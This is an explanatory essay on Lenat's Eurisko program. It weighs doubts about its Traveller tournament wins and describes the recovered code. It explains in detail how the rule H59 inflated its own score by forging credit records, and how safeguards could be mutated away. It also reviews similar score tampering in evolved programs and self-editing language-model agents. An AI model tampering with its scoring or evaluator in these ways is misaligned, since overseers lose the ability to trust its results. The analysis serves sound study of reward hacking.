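The critic has a stronger case about the fuel tenders. Eurisko supposedly used warships as tenders to get round a rule that a minimum share of the fleet's tonnage had to stay out of the battle, but the critic found no such rule. Lenat's 1983 paper on Eurisko mentions a different condition, that some ships had to be able to refuel, which did not require them to stay out of the fighting. Using warships as tankers might still have been a good idea, but if this was the only condition, Eurisko had less of a rule to get round than the story suggests.

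Another critic, in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, argues that the referees should have disqualified the whole fleet because it relied on drop tanks to make the required jump. A later reply says that the tournaments allowed drop tanks until 1983, and Lenat's paper also lists their removal among that year's changes. Housman's draft regulates the tanks instead of banning them, although BE's comments show that people were still working out when a ship with drop tanks met the jump requirement.

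In another thread, *What is a Safari Ship?*, *Traveller* players dispute a narrower point. One argues from the wording of the 1980 rules that external tanks count towards the tonnage that determines the size of a ship's bridge and crew. The tanks on Eurisko's main ships increased their tonnage by half, so the designs may have been illegal on this reading. Others reply that only the hull counts. The rulebook passages they quote do not define the term.

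### Did the organizers change the rules because of Eurisko?

Lenat wrote that the organizers changed the rules to remove the oddities Eurisko had found. Critics answer that rule changes were planned from the start. According to the opening post of *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, the printed rulebook set the maximum technology level at 12 for 1981, 13 for 1982 and 14 for 1983.

Housman also proposed changes that the schedule does not account for, because they had nothing to do with technology levels. Several of them bear directly on Eurisko's fleet.

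| Lenat's account | Housman's draft |
|---|---|
| The 1982 rules banned repairs | Proposes dropping repairs from tournaments |
| The 1982 rules slowed exchanges between the front line and the tenders | Proposes a safe area for tugs and drop tanks, four turns behind the lines |
| The 1982 rules made large weapons much cheaper | Calls spinal mounts too expensive for what they do, but proposes making them harder to knock out, with no change in price |
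| The 1982 rules outlawed the self-transporting fighter | No such proposal |
| Eurisko's ships carried a single laser just to absorb damage | Complains that designers buy single batteries for this purpose, and proposes that one hit should destroy a small battery |

The cheaper weapons may have come from the schedule after all. A player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* points out that power costs much less at technology level 13, which makes agility and spinal mounts cheaper too. This would also help explain why Lenat's fleet went from slow to fast in a year.

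Housman never mentions Lenat or Eurisko. He describes what "many players" did and says that "Rocks", ships built from hollowed-out asteroids, won more than one tournament, although *Note to Self* describes the winning fleets at the other two events as conventional. His list also includes problems that Lenat did not mention, such as robot pilots and missile launchers that never run out. The organizers seem to have been responding to a whole season of play, with Eurisko's fleet as a prominent example. Other players apparently used several of its tricks too.

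Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came only about a week before the second tournament. But the copy of the draft in his files is dated 4 February 1982, so he evidently had a good idea of the likely changes five months in advance.

### The threat to cancel the event

Accounts differ on how Lenat's tournament career ended. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers threatened to end the tournaments if he won again. In *Note to Self*, they only asked him not to take part. A magazine article quoted in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* says they threatened to cancel if he even entered, and a comment on another forum says they banned him for violating the spirit of the game.

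We have only Lenat's word that the organizers asked him to stay away, and only his word for the threat. One critic claims that people who ran the tournament dispute the threat, but does not name them, and adds that organizers who wanted Lenat out could have banned him. That is a reasonable doubt, though it does not show that nobody made the threat. In the revised version of his paper, which the journal received in October 1982, three months after the second win, Lenat still looks forward to the 1983 tournament as a "new challenge". If the organizers asked him to stay away, they probably did so after that.

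### Do Lenat's descriptions of the fleet contradict each other?

In 1983 Lenat described slow, heavily armoured ships, but in 2009 he told the journalist Malcolm Gladwell about a vast number of small boats with powerful weapons, no defence and no mobility. Critics take the discrepancy as a sign that he made the story up as he went along.

The 1983 paper partly answers this, because it describes a different fleet for each year, and only the 1981 ships were slow and armoured. Lenat may have been thinking of the unarmoured 1982 fleet when he spoke of boats without defences. But the 1982 ships were fast, so "no mobility" fits only the 1981 fleet, and neither fleet relied on large weapons. The heavily armed, defenceless ship of 1982 comes closest to the later description, but it was a specialist, unlike most of the fleet. The vast number is also wrong for 1981, when he had 96 ships. After 28 years,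 Lenat or the journalist could easily have merged the two fleets, and the later version does not reliably describe either one.

Some of the confusion comes from accounts other than Lenat's. The magazine article quoted on the players' forum describes his 1981 fleet as "agile little spacecraft" that nobody else had thought of. But the main ships were slow, and the runner-up had a similar fleet.

Lenat's early accounts differ in their numbers too. According to an earlier paper, which covers only the first tournament, Eurisko lost about a third of its main ships in a typical battle. In the battle he described in 1983, the fleet went from 96 ships to 46. If the specialized ships stayed out of the fighting, as he said they could, Eurisko lost 50 of its 75 main ships, or two thirds. The earlier paper also puts the computing time at about 500 hours. With Johnson's figure of 10,000 battles before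 the first tournament, that averages 3 minutes per battle. Lenat put the range at 2 to 30 minutes, so nearly all the battles would have to have been short. The figures are best read as rough recollections, even those from within two years of the event.

### Would a simpler search have won?

Chris Hallquist, in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, suspected that the wins had more to do with the game than with Eurisko. If the choice of fleet decides most battles, anyone who can simulate many battles on a computer has an enormous advantage. Hallquist proposed trying to reproduce the result with published methods such as genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best candidates so far. Success would suggest that nothing about Eurisko was essential to the win, and failure would be evidence that the program had something special.

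Lenat's own account gives this idea some support. A program that made small random changes and kept whatever won could have followed the early trends towards more, smaller and better-armoured ships without inventing any heuristics. Lenat argued that there were too many possible designs to sample systematically or at random, but his argument does not apply to a search that improves its best design step by step.

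But not every computer method would have worked, since the designers' own linear programming model failed. A successful method probably has to make whole fleets fight each other, because a design like the lifeboat killer is worth having only if the enemy may bring a lifeboat.

Players disagree about how hard this would have been. One critic in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* calls it "a fairly trivial computing exercise", but another player replies that other competitors would have done it if it had been trivial in 1981. A third thinks damage is easy to compute but choosing which ships to put in the front line is much harder. Few competitors, however skilled, could have left a Lisp machine running for hundreds of hours.

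The entrants also had little time to prepare. A contributor to *What is a Safari Ship?* found an advertisement that lists *Trillion Credit Squadron* among the publisher's new releases for the summer conventions of 1981, and infers that the entrants received early copies. The rules for building ships were older, but the tournament was new. This weakens another common doubt about the story, that dedicated players would have found all the loopholes long before a program did.

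Hallquist's explanation fits the second win less well. By Lenat's account, Eurisko could apply its general heuristics to the new rules, whereas a simple search would have had to start again. But a simple search could have started from the February draft, and Lenat did not say how long either approach took.

Hallquist asked whether anyone had tried the experiment, and nobody who replied reported a result. One person asked how anybody would recognize success, now that the tournaments seem to have ended and there is no known archive of entries. Hallquist suggested checking whether a new program's fleet resembled Eurisko's. A fight between the two fleets under the 1981 rules would be a better test, since a fleet quite unlike Eurisko's might also beat the conventional ones.

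### The recovered code

Until 2023, sceptics could also doubt that there was much of a program behind the wins. Lenat did not release Eurisko's source code and, when asked in later decades, said he had kept no copy. But on page 337 of his thesis, he had named the four files that made up AM and joked that anyone who wanted to steal the program should take them all. In November 2023, White_Flame searched for those filenames and found the Stanford archive, which held AM, Eurisko and material on *Traveller*.

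AM's files are the easiest to identify. white-flame's *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* collects them and notes some differences from the thesis. Lenat or a colleague had split one of the four files in two, and the file CON6 is much newer than the others, so running AM may require an older version from the archive. The Eurisko and *Traveller* files are less neatly separated, and some are in the same area as AM. White_Flame thought the Eurisko code might be complete. The *Traveller* files include Housman's draft from early 1982.

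Eurisko was written in Interlisp, a dialect of Lisp that few people still use. *The Medley Interlisp Project* (Young, Masinter and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort to make Medley, Interlisp's final release, work on modern computers. White_Flame reports that the user seveno4 started the recovered program in Medley "with almost no changes", and *What people are saying*, the Interlisp project's page of notices, mentions a video demonstration from 2024.

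So a working Eurisko existed, but that doesn't show it could design winning fleets, and White_Flame does not report rerunning the fleet search. A rerun could not retrace the original search, because the early mutations were random and no published account records what Lenat deleted each morning. It could, however, show how far the program gets when nobody intervenes.

Saved data from the original runs would show more about how to divide the credit between Lenat and Eurisko. Every unit in Eurisko has a slot that records when it was created and either the person who typed it in or the heuristic that produced it. A complete set of units from July 1981 would show which design rules Eurisko had written and which were Lenat's, though not the rules he had thrown away. But such a set may never have reached the archive, because the runs took place on personal Lisp machines and the archive preserves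 files from a different computer.

The same difficulty affects H59, the heuristic that listed itself as a discoverer of other rules' results. Eurisko created H59 during a run, so the code Lenat wrote by hand would not contain it. It could have survived only if someone saved a copy of the units while H59 was still among them, and White_Flame does not mention finding such a copy.

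## What happened when Eurisko's rules changed its own scores and code?

H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko synthesized. According to Lenat, it quickly reached a Worth of 999, one point below the maximum. He examined the rule with some excitement but could not at first see why it was so good. When he watched it run, he found that whenever a new conjecture appeared with a high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

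Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, tells the story slightly differently. In his version, the new rule's Worth kept rising during a run, although the rule did nothing useful. It found the new concepts with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots, which record who or what produced each unit. The two versions differ on whether H59 added its name to conjectures or to concepts in general, but this may matter little because Eurisko stored both as units. Both versions come from Lenat, and neither includes the rule's code.

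H59 is a case of score tampering, which means raising a score by changing the scoring process or its records instead of doing better at the task. H59 had discovered nothing, and its score was high only because the record of discoverers was false. The wargame fleets, by contrast, exploited badly written rules but did win their simulated battles, and the simulator recorded the results correctly.

### How Eurisko recorded credit

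To do this, H59 needed write access to the records (the ability to change them), which every heuristic had. *Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981) includes the log of a run from the early hours of 20 March 1981, which shows how the rules used this access in their normal work.

When a rule proposed a task for the agenda, it attached a note, such as "CreditTo H1", with the names of the rules that would receive credit for the outcome. H1 was a rule for specializing any action that sometimes works well but mostly produces trash. The code H1 used to add tasks to the agenda contained the name H1, and Eurisko could mutate this name like any other piece of code.

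During the run, Eurisko applied the rule H1 to itself and produced variants called H1-1, H1-2 and so on. These variants soon proposed tasks too, and most were credited under their own names. But a mutation had altered the part of H1-2's code that adds tasks, and the altered code still named H1 as the rule to credit. One task in the log must have come from H1-2, judging by its place in the sequence, but it was credited to H1. A later mutation produced another variant of H1, with an instruction to credit H1-2.

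None of these rules did what H59 did, but they show that ordinary mutation could put the wrong names into the credit records. A rule that lost its useful part but kept its signature would resemble H59. Lenat did not explain how H59 arose, so this is only one way it could have happened.

Eurisko could also mutate the scores, because Worth was a slot like any other. It made one copy of H1 with a Worth of 291 instead of 705, and another with 127 instead of 707. It made altered versions of the Worth slot, Worth-1 and Worth-2, and then produced variants of H1 that would store their conjectures' scores in these slots instead of in Worth.

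### A model of shared credit

Lenat published no formula for updating Worth, and White_Flame remarks that the papers on AM and Eurisko avoided technical details. The March log suggests the steps were small. H1's Worth rose from 705 to 707 over eight tasks, two of which produced new units credited to H1. The following model therefore uses illustrative numbers, not Eurisko's, to show how a rule like H59 could reach the top of the scale.

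Suppose that a rule P makes conjectures, and that every second one is good. A rule S makes none, but it adds its name to each good conjecture that P makes. Both rules start with a Worth of 500. When a conjecture carries a rule's name, the rule's Worth, W, moves a fifth of the way towards the value of the conjecture, V, which is 1000 for a good conjecture and 0 for a poor one:

W(new) = W + 0.2 × (V − W)

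P's first conjecture is good, so both rules' scores rise to 600. Its second is poor, so P's score falls to 480, but S stays at 600 because its name is not on that conjecture.

| Conjectures made by P | Good ones | Worth of P | Worth of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 1 | 480 | 600 |
| 6 | 3 | 459 | 744 |
| 10 | 5 | 450 | 836 |
| 20 | 10 | 445 | 946 |
| 56 | 28 | 444 | 999 |

P's Worth ends up alternating between 444 and 556, which is about right for a rule that succeeds half the time. S's Worth reaches 999 because S is credited for every success and never penalized for a failure. If S signed all of P's conjectures, good and poor, the two rules would have the same Worth throughout. H59 was also selective, signing only conjectures that already had a high Worth.

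S rises even faster when it has more rules to copy from. It still needs 28 good conjectures to reach 999, but if ten rules like P take turns, each has to supply only about three. A signing rule can therefore overtake every productive rule before any of them has much of a record.

Dividing the credit does not solve the problem, because S still ranks above P even though S does none of the work. Suppose each rule earns 500 instead of 1000 when two are named on a good conjecture. S then stays at 500 rather than approaching the maximum. But P gets only half the credit for its own work, and its Worth falls until it moves between 222 and 278.

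These scores mattered because Eurisko gave priority to rules with a high Worth. Suppose the program in the model picks one of the two rules at random each turn, with probability proportional to its Worth. At the start, P gets half the turns. Once S reaches 999, P gets about a third, so the program makes about a third fewer conjectures in the same number of turns. If the program always picked the rule with the higher Worth, P would never run again after its first poor conjecture. S would then have no new conjectures to sign, but it would keep its score because only new conjectures change a rule's Worth in this model.

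Eurisko's real preference was milder than that, and its scores also reflected other factors. Lenat's notes on the energy gun list how compact a unit is, how little computing time it has wasted, and how many useful analogies and modifications it has led to. A rule that ran often without result could have lost Worth for wasting time. But a rule that only adds a name to a list would probably be short and quick, so H59 might not have lost much Worth this way.

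The code in the March log shows two more ways in which a high score spread. When H1 proposed a task, it set the task's priority to the average of its own Worth and the Worth of the concept involved. For a concept with a Worth of 500, a rule at 500 would give the task a priority of 500, and a rule at 999 would give it about 750. H1 also set the starting Worth of its conjectures, with its own Worth weighted at one quarter, so a rise from 500 to 999 would add about 125 points to each one. If conjectures with a high Worth then brought more credit to the rules named on them, one false credit could lead to more credit without further forgery.

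A high score also protected a rule from deletion. One heuristic in the log, summarized as "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage", looked for rules whose products had never found any use. If the Worth of such a rule had fallen to 175 or less, Eurisko ran some hindsight rules on it, presumably to draw lessons like those from the failure of H12′, and then deleted it. H59's Worth of 999 was too high for this heuristic to delete it.

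### The protected layer

Lenat found this type of trick "particularly difficult" to prevent. The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, so they would also have had access to any safeguard he added.

Suppose Lenat had added a check that let a rule sign a conjecture only if the rule had taken part in the task that produced it. If the check was ordinary Eurisko code, mutation could alter it. Most alterations would break something. But if one disabled the check, rules like H59 could sign results again and gain Worth, and Eurisko would keep them and run them more often. No rule would have to be designed to attack the safeguard, because any change that happened to get past it would raise scores.

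Lenat eventually put a small "meta-level" of code where Eurisko's rules could not change it. The original design had left even the control procedure open to change. He did not list what the protected code contained. If it included the routines that record discoverers and update Worth, then a rule could no longer list itself as a discoverer of another rule's conjecture, or disable the check that prevented this.

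Such a layer still depends on the information it receives. In the March log, H1 calculated the starting Worth of its own conjectures. If rules could still do this, a rule could overrate everything it produced and receive credit for it, even if the protected routines worked exactly as Lenat had written them. Moving the calculation into the protected layer would stop this too, but then Lenat would have to specify in advance how to value a conjecture in any field, which was one of the things he hoped the program would learn.

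Protection also does not settle which rules deserve credit. Lenat could not limit each discovery to one name, because he believed that each of AM's discoveries drew on more than thirty heuristics. Checking that a rule had run during the task would not exclude H59 either, since H59 had to run to add its name. A better check would repeat the task without the rule and see whether the conjecture still appeared. For a discovery with thirty names on it, that could mean thirty more runs, and even these could mislead if two rules could each do the same job.

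Lenat reported no test of the protected layer and no later case of a rule bypassing it. He also did not say what became of H59, how long it had held its high score, or how much it had distorted the search. Lenat found the problem himself by examining a rule with an unusually high score, and his account does not mention anything in the program that had identified H59 as a mistake.

### Was H59 part of the wargame?

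Some later retellings place H59 in the wargame, as if it were a fleet-design rule that had been credited with the others. Lenat reports it in a different part of his paper, directly after H12, under "Heuretics", his name for the study of heuristics. Johnson also describes it as a program bug, well after his account of the tournament.

If Lenat numbered heuristics in the order in which they appeared, the numbering suggests that H59 existed before he encoded the game. The three heuristics he added to manage simulated battles were H61, H62 and H63, and the unit for the energy gun dates from 4 June 1981. Lenat had also given Eurisko fifty heuristics for its work in mathematics, so a number just above fifty would fit one of the first rules that the program made for itself.

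The March log may narrow the date further. The only numbered rules in its early tasks are H1 to H12 and variants of H1, which would put H59 between late March and early June 1981. But this dating is an inference. In March, Eurisko gave its own rules names like H1-5 rather than the next whole number, so H59 must have got its name in some other way, perhaps from Lenat later. The March run may also have used only some of the rules that existed then.

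### The rule against machine-made rules

Lenat described the other strange bug in the same passage. While conducting what he called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko synthesized a heuristic to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. The rule applied to itself, since Eurisko had made it too. Eurisko chose it as one of the first to eliminate, which ended the problem.

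Richard Forsyth told the story differently in a 1984 book on expert systems. He worded the rule as "IF a rule is machine-made, THEN delete it" and explained that Eurisko had found that human rules tended to be better than its own. In his version, the rule deleted itself first, so the program lost no others. Lenat wrote only that it was one of the first rules deleted, so others may have gone before it, and he did not mention any comparison with human rules. Forsyth may have heard more than Lenat published, or he may have made the story neater.

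Lenat was right to call the outcome lucky. If Eurisko had deleted its machine-made rules in random order, it would have deleted, on average, half of the others before this one. With 21 such rules, that would have been ten rules, useful or not. Lenat did not say how many there were or how Eurisko chose the order.

People on the project had expected something like this. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), a draft description kept among Lenat's files, gives the example of a heuristic that destroys any unit requiring too many running statistics, and that eventually "might apply to itself and suicide". This could happen because Eurisko treated heuristics as concepts, so a rule about all units also covered the unit containing that rule, unless someone wrote an exception.

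Applying the later rule's advice also required telling machine-made heuristics from human ones. The MyCreator slot, where H59 wrote its name in Johnson's version, was the natural place to look. If both rules used this slot, false signatures could also have affected which units looked machine-made.

### EQ, EQUAL and the atoms

Eurisko also damaged itself while learning to program. Lenat had given it units for 200 of the most common Interlisp functions and for about half of Eurisko's own functions. These units let it study and modify parts of its own code.

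Two of the Interlisp functions test whether things are the same. EQUAL compares contents, so it returns true for two separate lists that both consist of A and B. EQ returns true only if its two inputs are the same object in memory. EQ is faster because it doesn't compare the contents of lists.

Lenat had not recorded any connection between EQ and EQUAL. Eurisko collected examples and counterexamples of each and conjectured, correctly, that EQ is a stricter version of EQUAL. One of its heuristics then suggested putting an EQ test at the front of EQUAL to speed it up. To Lenat's surprise, this worked. A small bug in Interlisp-D, the version of Lisp he was using, had made EQUAL much too slow when its inputs were the same object. The discovery led to an immediate fix.

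Eurisko then went through its own code, replacing EQUAL with EQ in some places and EQ with EQUAL in others. Lenat had chosen between them with some care when he wrote the program, so most changes from EQ to EQUAL were useless and most changes from EQUAL to EQ introduced bugs. For example, a test that should have accepted two matching lists now rejected them if they were stored separately. Occasionally, a change improved the code.

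The heuristic behind these changes was to replace a function wherever possible if a faster one could often take its place. "Often" is too weak a condition, because a replacement that works in 99 cases out of 100 can still break a program that meets the remaining case. Eurisko later produced a narrower rule, to use EQ instead of EQUAL where possible to save time. Lenat recognized this as valid advice, but the programmer still has to work out when the replacement is safe.

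Next, Eurisko defined the set of structures that can be EQUAL without being EQ, and then the set of everything else. The second set was Lisp's atoms, which are indivisible items such as names. Programmers already knew about atoms, but Eurisko had not been given the concept. Lenat joked that the program, like humankind, could destroy its environment once it had discovered atoms.

Eurisko overwrote the CDR of atoms, which can destroy information that Lisp keeps about them. The CDR of a list is everything after its first element. An atom is not a list, so a program ordinarily has no reason to change its CDR. Many parts of a program can use the same atom, so the damage may appear far from the code that caused it. Lenat wrote that once Eurisko had this ability, the damage was hard to prevent.

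Eurisko made a similar discovery about joining lists. APPEND copies the first list before attaching the second to it, whereas NCONC attaches the second list directly to the original. NCONC is faster, but it changes the first list for any other code that uses it. After these discoveries about EQ and NCONC, Eurisko defined a class of functions that are fast but dangerous. Lenat considered this a useful concept for any Interlisp programmer.

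Eurisko also learned from its mistakes with AND. It generalized some of the tests in its code by removing one of the conditions joined by AND, and this often caused errors. For example, a test might check that something is a number and is greater than 3. Without the first condition, the program may try to compare a word with 3 and fail. Eurisko derived a heuristic that distinguishes two uses of AND, one where the conditions must come in a certain order and one where the order does not matter. Removing a condition is likely to work only in the second case.

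In this field, Eurisko turned some of its failures into useful knowledge, as it had with H12′. Lenat added that, as with heuristics, Eurisko's changes succeeded only where he had split the code among small slots.

### Errors in the control code

Eurisko's changes to its control procedure never worked. Lenat blamed the resulting bugs on an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning, among other things.

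Eurisko's structure may also have been a reason. When a heuristic fails, Eurisko can review the task, lower the heuristic's Worth and perhaps learn from the mistake. The control procedure runs these reviews. If Eurisko breaks that procedure, it may no longer be able to record that the change was bad, so it has little chance to learn from the error.

Eurisko could correct some smaller faults without human help. Johnson mentions mutant heuristics that did little more than trigger themselves repeatedly. Eurisko could detect the danger of such loops from its records of how long each function normally took. It also found, and could correct, many new rules whose supposedly quick test for relevance took longer than the slow one.

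This did not catch everything. The run of 20 March stalled after 118 tasks in a function that checks a list for repeated items. The function had no instruction to stop at the end of the list. The operator interrupted the run, added the missing instruction and continued. The function had an edit date of 7 March, so a human programmer probably made the mistake, not Eurisko.

### Why H59 lasted

Eurisko changed existing rules, ran the results and adjusted their scores. This process produced both a rule that raised its own score and a rule that destroyed itself. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that the changes themselves favoured self-serving rules.

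In the first 167 tasks of the March log, several mutations affected scores or credit, but none visibly benefited the rule that contained it. Some lowered the Worth of a copy, while others gave the credit to a related rule or put a conjecture's score in an unusual slot. This sample is small and covers only attempts to specialize rules. Specializing a number seems to have meant making it smaller, so attempts to generalize rules might have raised some scores.

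The difference came afterwards, when Eurisko selected which rules to keep. Suppose that out of every thousand mutations, ten make a rule lose credit it deserves and one makes a rule gain credit it doesn't deserve. Eurisko runs the ten rules less because their Worth has fallen, and may eventually delete them, while it keeps the rule that gained Worth and runs it more. Someone who then looks at the highest-scoring rules will find that rule and none of the ten. A strong bias towards self-serving rules can therefore appear among the survivors even if mutations rarely produce such rules. This explanation does not require Eurisko to have wanted a high score, though whether H59 was an agent is a separate question.

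The same selection removed H12′, because that rule did nothing to change the counts by which the program judged it. H59 could edit a list of names that the program relied on. The EQ errors had a different cause. Eurisko could easily measure the time a faster function saved, but the wrong answers might not appear until later, in another part of the program. A harmful change could therefore look good without any rule falsifying a record.

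Lenat did not count the rules of either kind that Eurisko produced. He chose H59 and the self-deleting rule as examples of strange bugs, and both were easy to notice. He would have had much less reason to investigate a rule that added its name to only a few conjectures and whose Worth settled at 600.

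## Which other programs have done the same, and which have not?

Eurisko's rule H59 raised its own score, called Worth, because the program's rules could write to the records that determined their Worth. Many other programs generate candidates, score them and build on the best, but few give their candidates as much write access as Eurisko did.

| Program | What it searched | What scored the candidates | What the candidates could change | Known score tampering |
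|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | mathematical concepts | fixed heuristics that judged interest | nothing in the scoring | none |
| Meta-DENDRAL | rules for reading chemical spectra | agreement with fixed data | nothing in the scoring | none |
| BACON | formulas linking measured quantities | whether a formula's value stayed constant | nothing in the scoring | none |
| Cyrano | concepts and its own heuristics | tests on examples | the heuristics, by design | none, but unfinished |
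| Classifier systems | rules with conditions and actions | payments between rules | who shares a payment, but not the payment code | none, but some rules collect unearned credit |
| Simulated evolution | creatures or programs | a simulator or a set of tests | usually only their own behaviour | at least one case |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the code of programming agents | benchmark tests | their own code, including evidence used in scoring | at least one case |

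### Programs that could not reach their scores

In AM, heuristics scored concepts. The concepts did not act on the scores, and the heuristics were fixed, so no rule could gain from a false record of its success.

Lenat did not plan this as a safeguard. He explained in his thesis that he had put few constraints on the form of a heuristic's conditions, which made it hard for AM to inspect its heuristics or write new ones. He had assumed that only he would ever need to do that. By the end of the project, he listed this as perhaps AM's most serious limitation.

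Lenat wrote AM, so he was the person best placed to inflate its results. If AM missed a discovery, he could probably find a rule that would lead to it. He warned that a rule useful for nothing else would merely encode the answer, and AM would seem to have made the discovery by general methods. He thought a programmer should give up the discovery rather than add such a rule.

DENDRAL, a Stanford project begun in the 1960s, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the fragments a molecule breaks into. Its learning program, Meta-DENDRAL, looked for general rules to explain a collection of spectra. According to Lenat, it had a fixed task, a fixed set of data, fixed rule templates and a fixed chemical vocabulary to fill them in. A rule built this way could describe how a molecule breaks but could not refer to its own score.

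BACON, by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others, looked for numerical laws in tables of measurements using a few main heuristics. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. If a quantity stayed constant, it reported a law. Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow presented their work on scientific discovery in a 1987 book, which Thagard praised in his review, *Computerized Creativity*, for showing how fertile a computational approach could be.

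The planets make a good example. Let D be a planet's distance from the Sun and P the time it takes to complete an orbit, both measured relative to the Earth's.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
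| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D by D/P and gets D²/P, which rises as D/P falls. It then multiplies D/P by D²/P and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

Score tampering was impossible here because a formula cannot change the distance of Mars, but rule exploitation was possible. D divided by D is constant whatever the data, so a program that looked only for constancy would accept it as a law. The programmer has to exclude such formulas or notice them afterwards.

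The lack of known tampering by Meta-DENDRAL and BACON therefore needs no further explanation, and it is not evidence that programs like Eurisko usually behave well.

### Cyrano

Cyrano, Kenneth Haase's reworking of Eurisko, is a better comparison because Haase also wanted a program that could change its own heuristics. In 1986 he argued that every discovery program must eventually do this, since its methods become less effective as it gains concepts. Cyrano was to analyse its heuristics, modify them and produce specialized versions according to how well they had performed. A false record of performance could in principle have distorted these changes too.

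Several features of Cyrano's design would have made H59's trick harder or less rewarding, although Haase had other reasons for them. He dropped Eurisko's ranking of tasks, so a high score could not move a task to the front. Cyrano instead chose a class of related tasks and carried out all of them, in some order or at random. It also kept its concepts in a network that showed which were special cases of which. A new concept could be placed above or below existing ones, but it could not change how those were related to each other.

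Cyrano tested a conjecture by collecting cases to which it applied and checking them. For "all primes are odd", it would generate primes and see whether they were odd. One counterexample refuted the conjecture, and a set number of favourable examples confirmed it. A rule could not get a conjecture accepted by attaching its own name to it. But a rule that could choose the examples might get this conjecture confirmed with 3, 5, 7 and 11 before Cyrano tried 2. By 1987 Haase had a test less open to this. To judge a way of dividing objects into groups, Cyrano applied it to a random sample and compared the size of each group with the size of the whole.

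Neither of Haase's papers mentions score tampering, but Cyrano had little opportunity to produce any. The early prototype reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. It also copied most of Eurisko's control structure, so it may have had the same weakness. The redesigned version was unfinished in 1986, when its tasks only generated examples. A year later, Haase wrote that it had not advanced far enough for him to learn how to discard poor abstractions. Nothing in the published design would prevent a rule like H59.

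### Rules that pay one another

In the 1970s John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, developed a different solution to the problem of credit assignment. His classifier systems consist of many simple rules, called classifiers. Each one responds to certain messages by posting another message or taking an action, and has a strength that works like a bank balance.

Classifiers that match the current messages bid for the right to act, typically with a fixed fraction of their strength. Each winner transfers its bid to the classifiers that posted the messages it matched. The classifiers active when the environment supplies a reward share it equally. Holland called this the bucket brigade and compared it to trade, in which each classifier buys from its suppliers and sells to its customers, and the environment is the final customer. A genetic algorithm then copies and recombines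 the stronger classifiers to make new ones.

Suppose that rules A, B and C always act in that order and that C's action earns a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. A responds to the environment, so its bid leaves the system. B's bid goes to A, and C's bid goes to B.

| Rewards earned | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
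| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 3 | 100 | 111 | 208 |
| 10 | 128 | 206 | 361 |
| 30 | 335 | 427 | 483 |
| long run | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The first reward goes entirely to C. This raises C's bid, which benefits B, and B's higher bids later benefit A. All three rules settle at 500, where each bid is 50. No rule needs information about the whole sequence, and the program doesn't need a list of discoverers like the one H59 added its name to.

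Suppose we add a rule D that becomes active at the same moment as C but contributes nothing. D responds to a message from the environment, so it passes no strength back to A or B. C and D each get half the reward, and in the long run all four rules have a strength of 250. D is as strong as the useful rules and has halved their strength. If the genetic algorithm brings the number of copies of D to four, the reward splits five ways, and every rule settles at 100.

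Writers on classifier systems call rules of this kind parasites. Unlike H59, D forges nothing. The payment code is fixed, D cannot write to its own strength, and every payment follows the rules of the scheme. By this report's definitions, this is rule exploitation, not score tampering. It happens because being active when the reward arrives is only a rough sign of having helped to earn it.

The bids limit parasites to some extent. If D were active at all three steps, it would lose three bids for every reward, and its strength would settle at about 92 just after each reward. A parasite prospers only if it is active when the reward comes and inactive the rest of the time. H59 was selective in a similar way, but it lost little or nothing by signing a conjecture. Also unlike H59, D never overtakes the rule whose reward it shares.

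### Creatures and programs in simulated evolution

Simulated evolution repeatedly scores a population of designs and copies the best ones with random changes. It needs no rules about how to search, so a design can gain an unexpected advantage that no heuristic suggested.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and many colleagues, collects first-hand accounts of such surprises. Researchers had mostly told these stories to one another, because they rarely suited a scientific paper. In one well-known case, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on how fast they moved, hoping they would learn to walk. Some grew tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. This was rule exploitation, because the creatures really did move fast and had no access to the code that measured their speed. Sims changed the test so that creatures had time to settle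 before he measured them.

Another case did involve write access. Evolving programs earned points if their output was close to a stored set of correct answers. Programs that were plainly still broken suddenly got perfect scores. One of them had interfered with the stored answers when it ran, and the scoring code then gave full marks to every program in the population. Nobody had meant to give the programs access to their evaluator, but they ran on the same machine as the files it relied on.

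The program responsible gained less from this than H59 did, because it received the same perfect score as all its rivals and so selection did not favor it. The main damage was that the scores no longer distinguished good programs from bad ones.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents its collection of stories as evidence that surprises may be a universal property of complex evolving systems. The stories show that very different systems can produce surprises, but not how often they do, because contributors sent in cases that had surprised them and had no reason to report the many runs that went as planned.

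### Language models that edit their own programs

Eurisko's closest modern relatives use a language model to propose changes to the program that runs the model. They are usually traced to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered such proofs impossible in practice and replaced them with tests.

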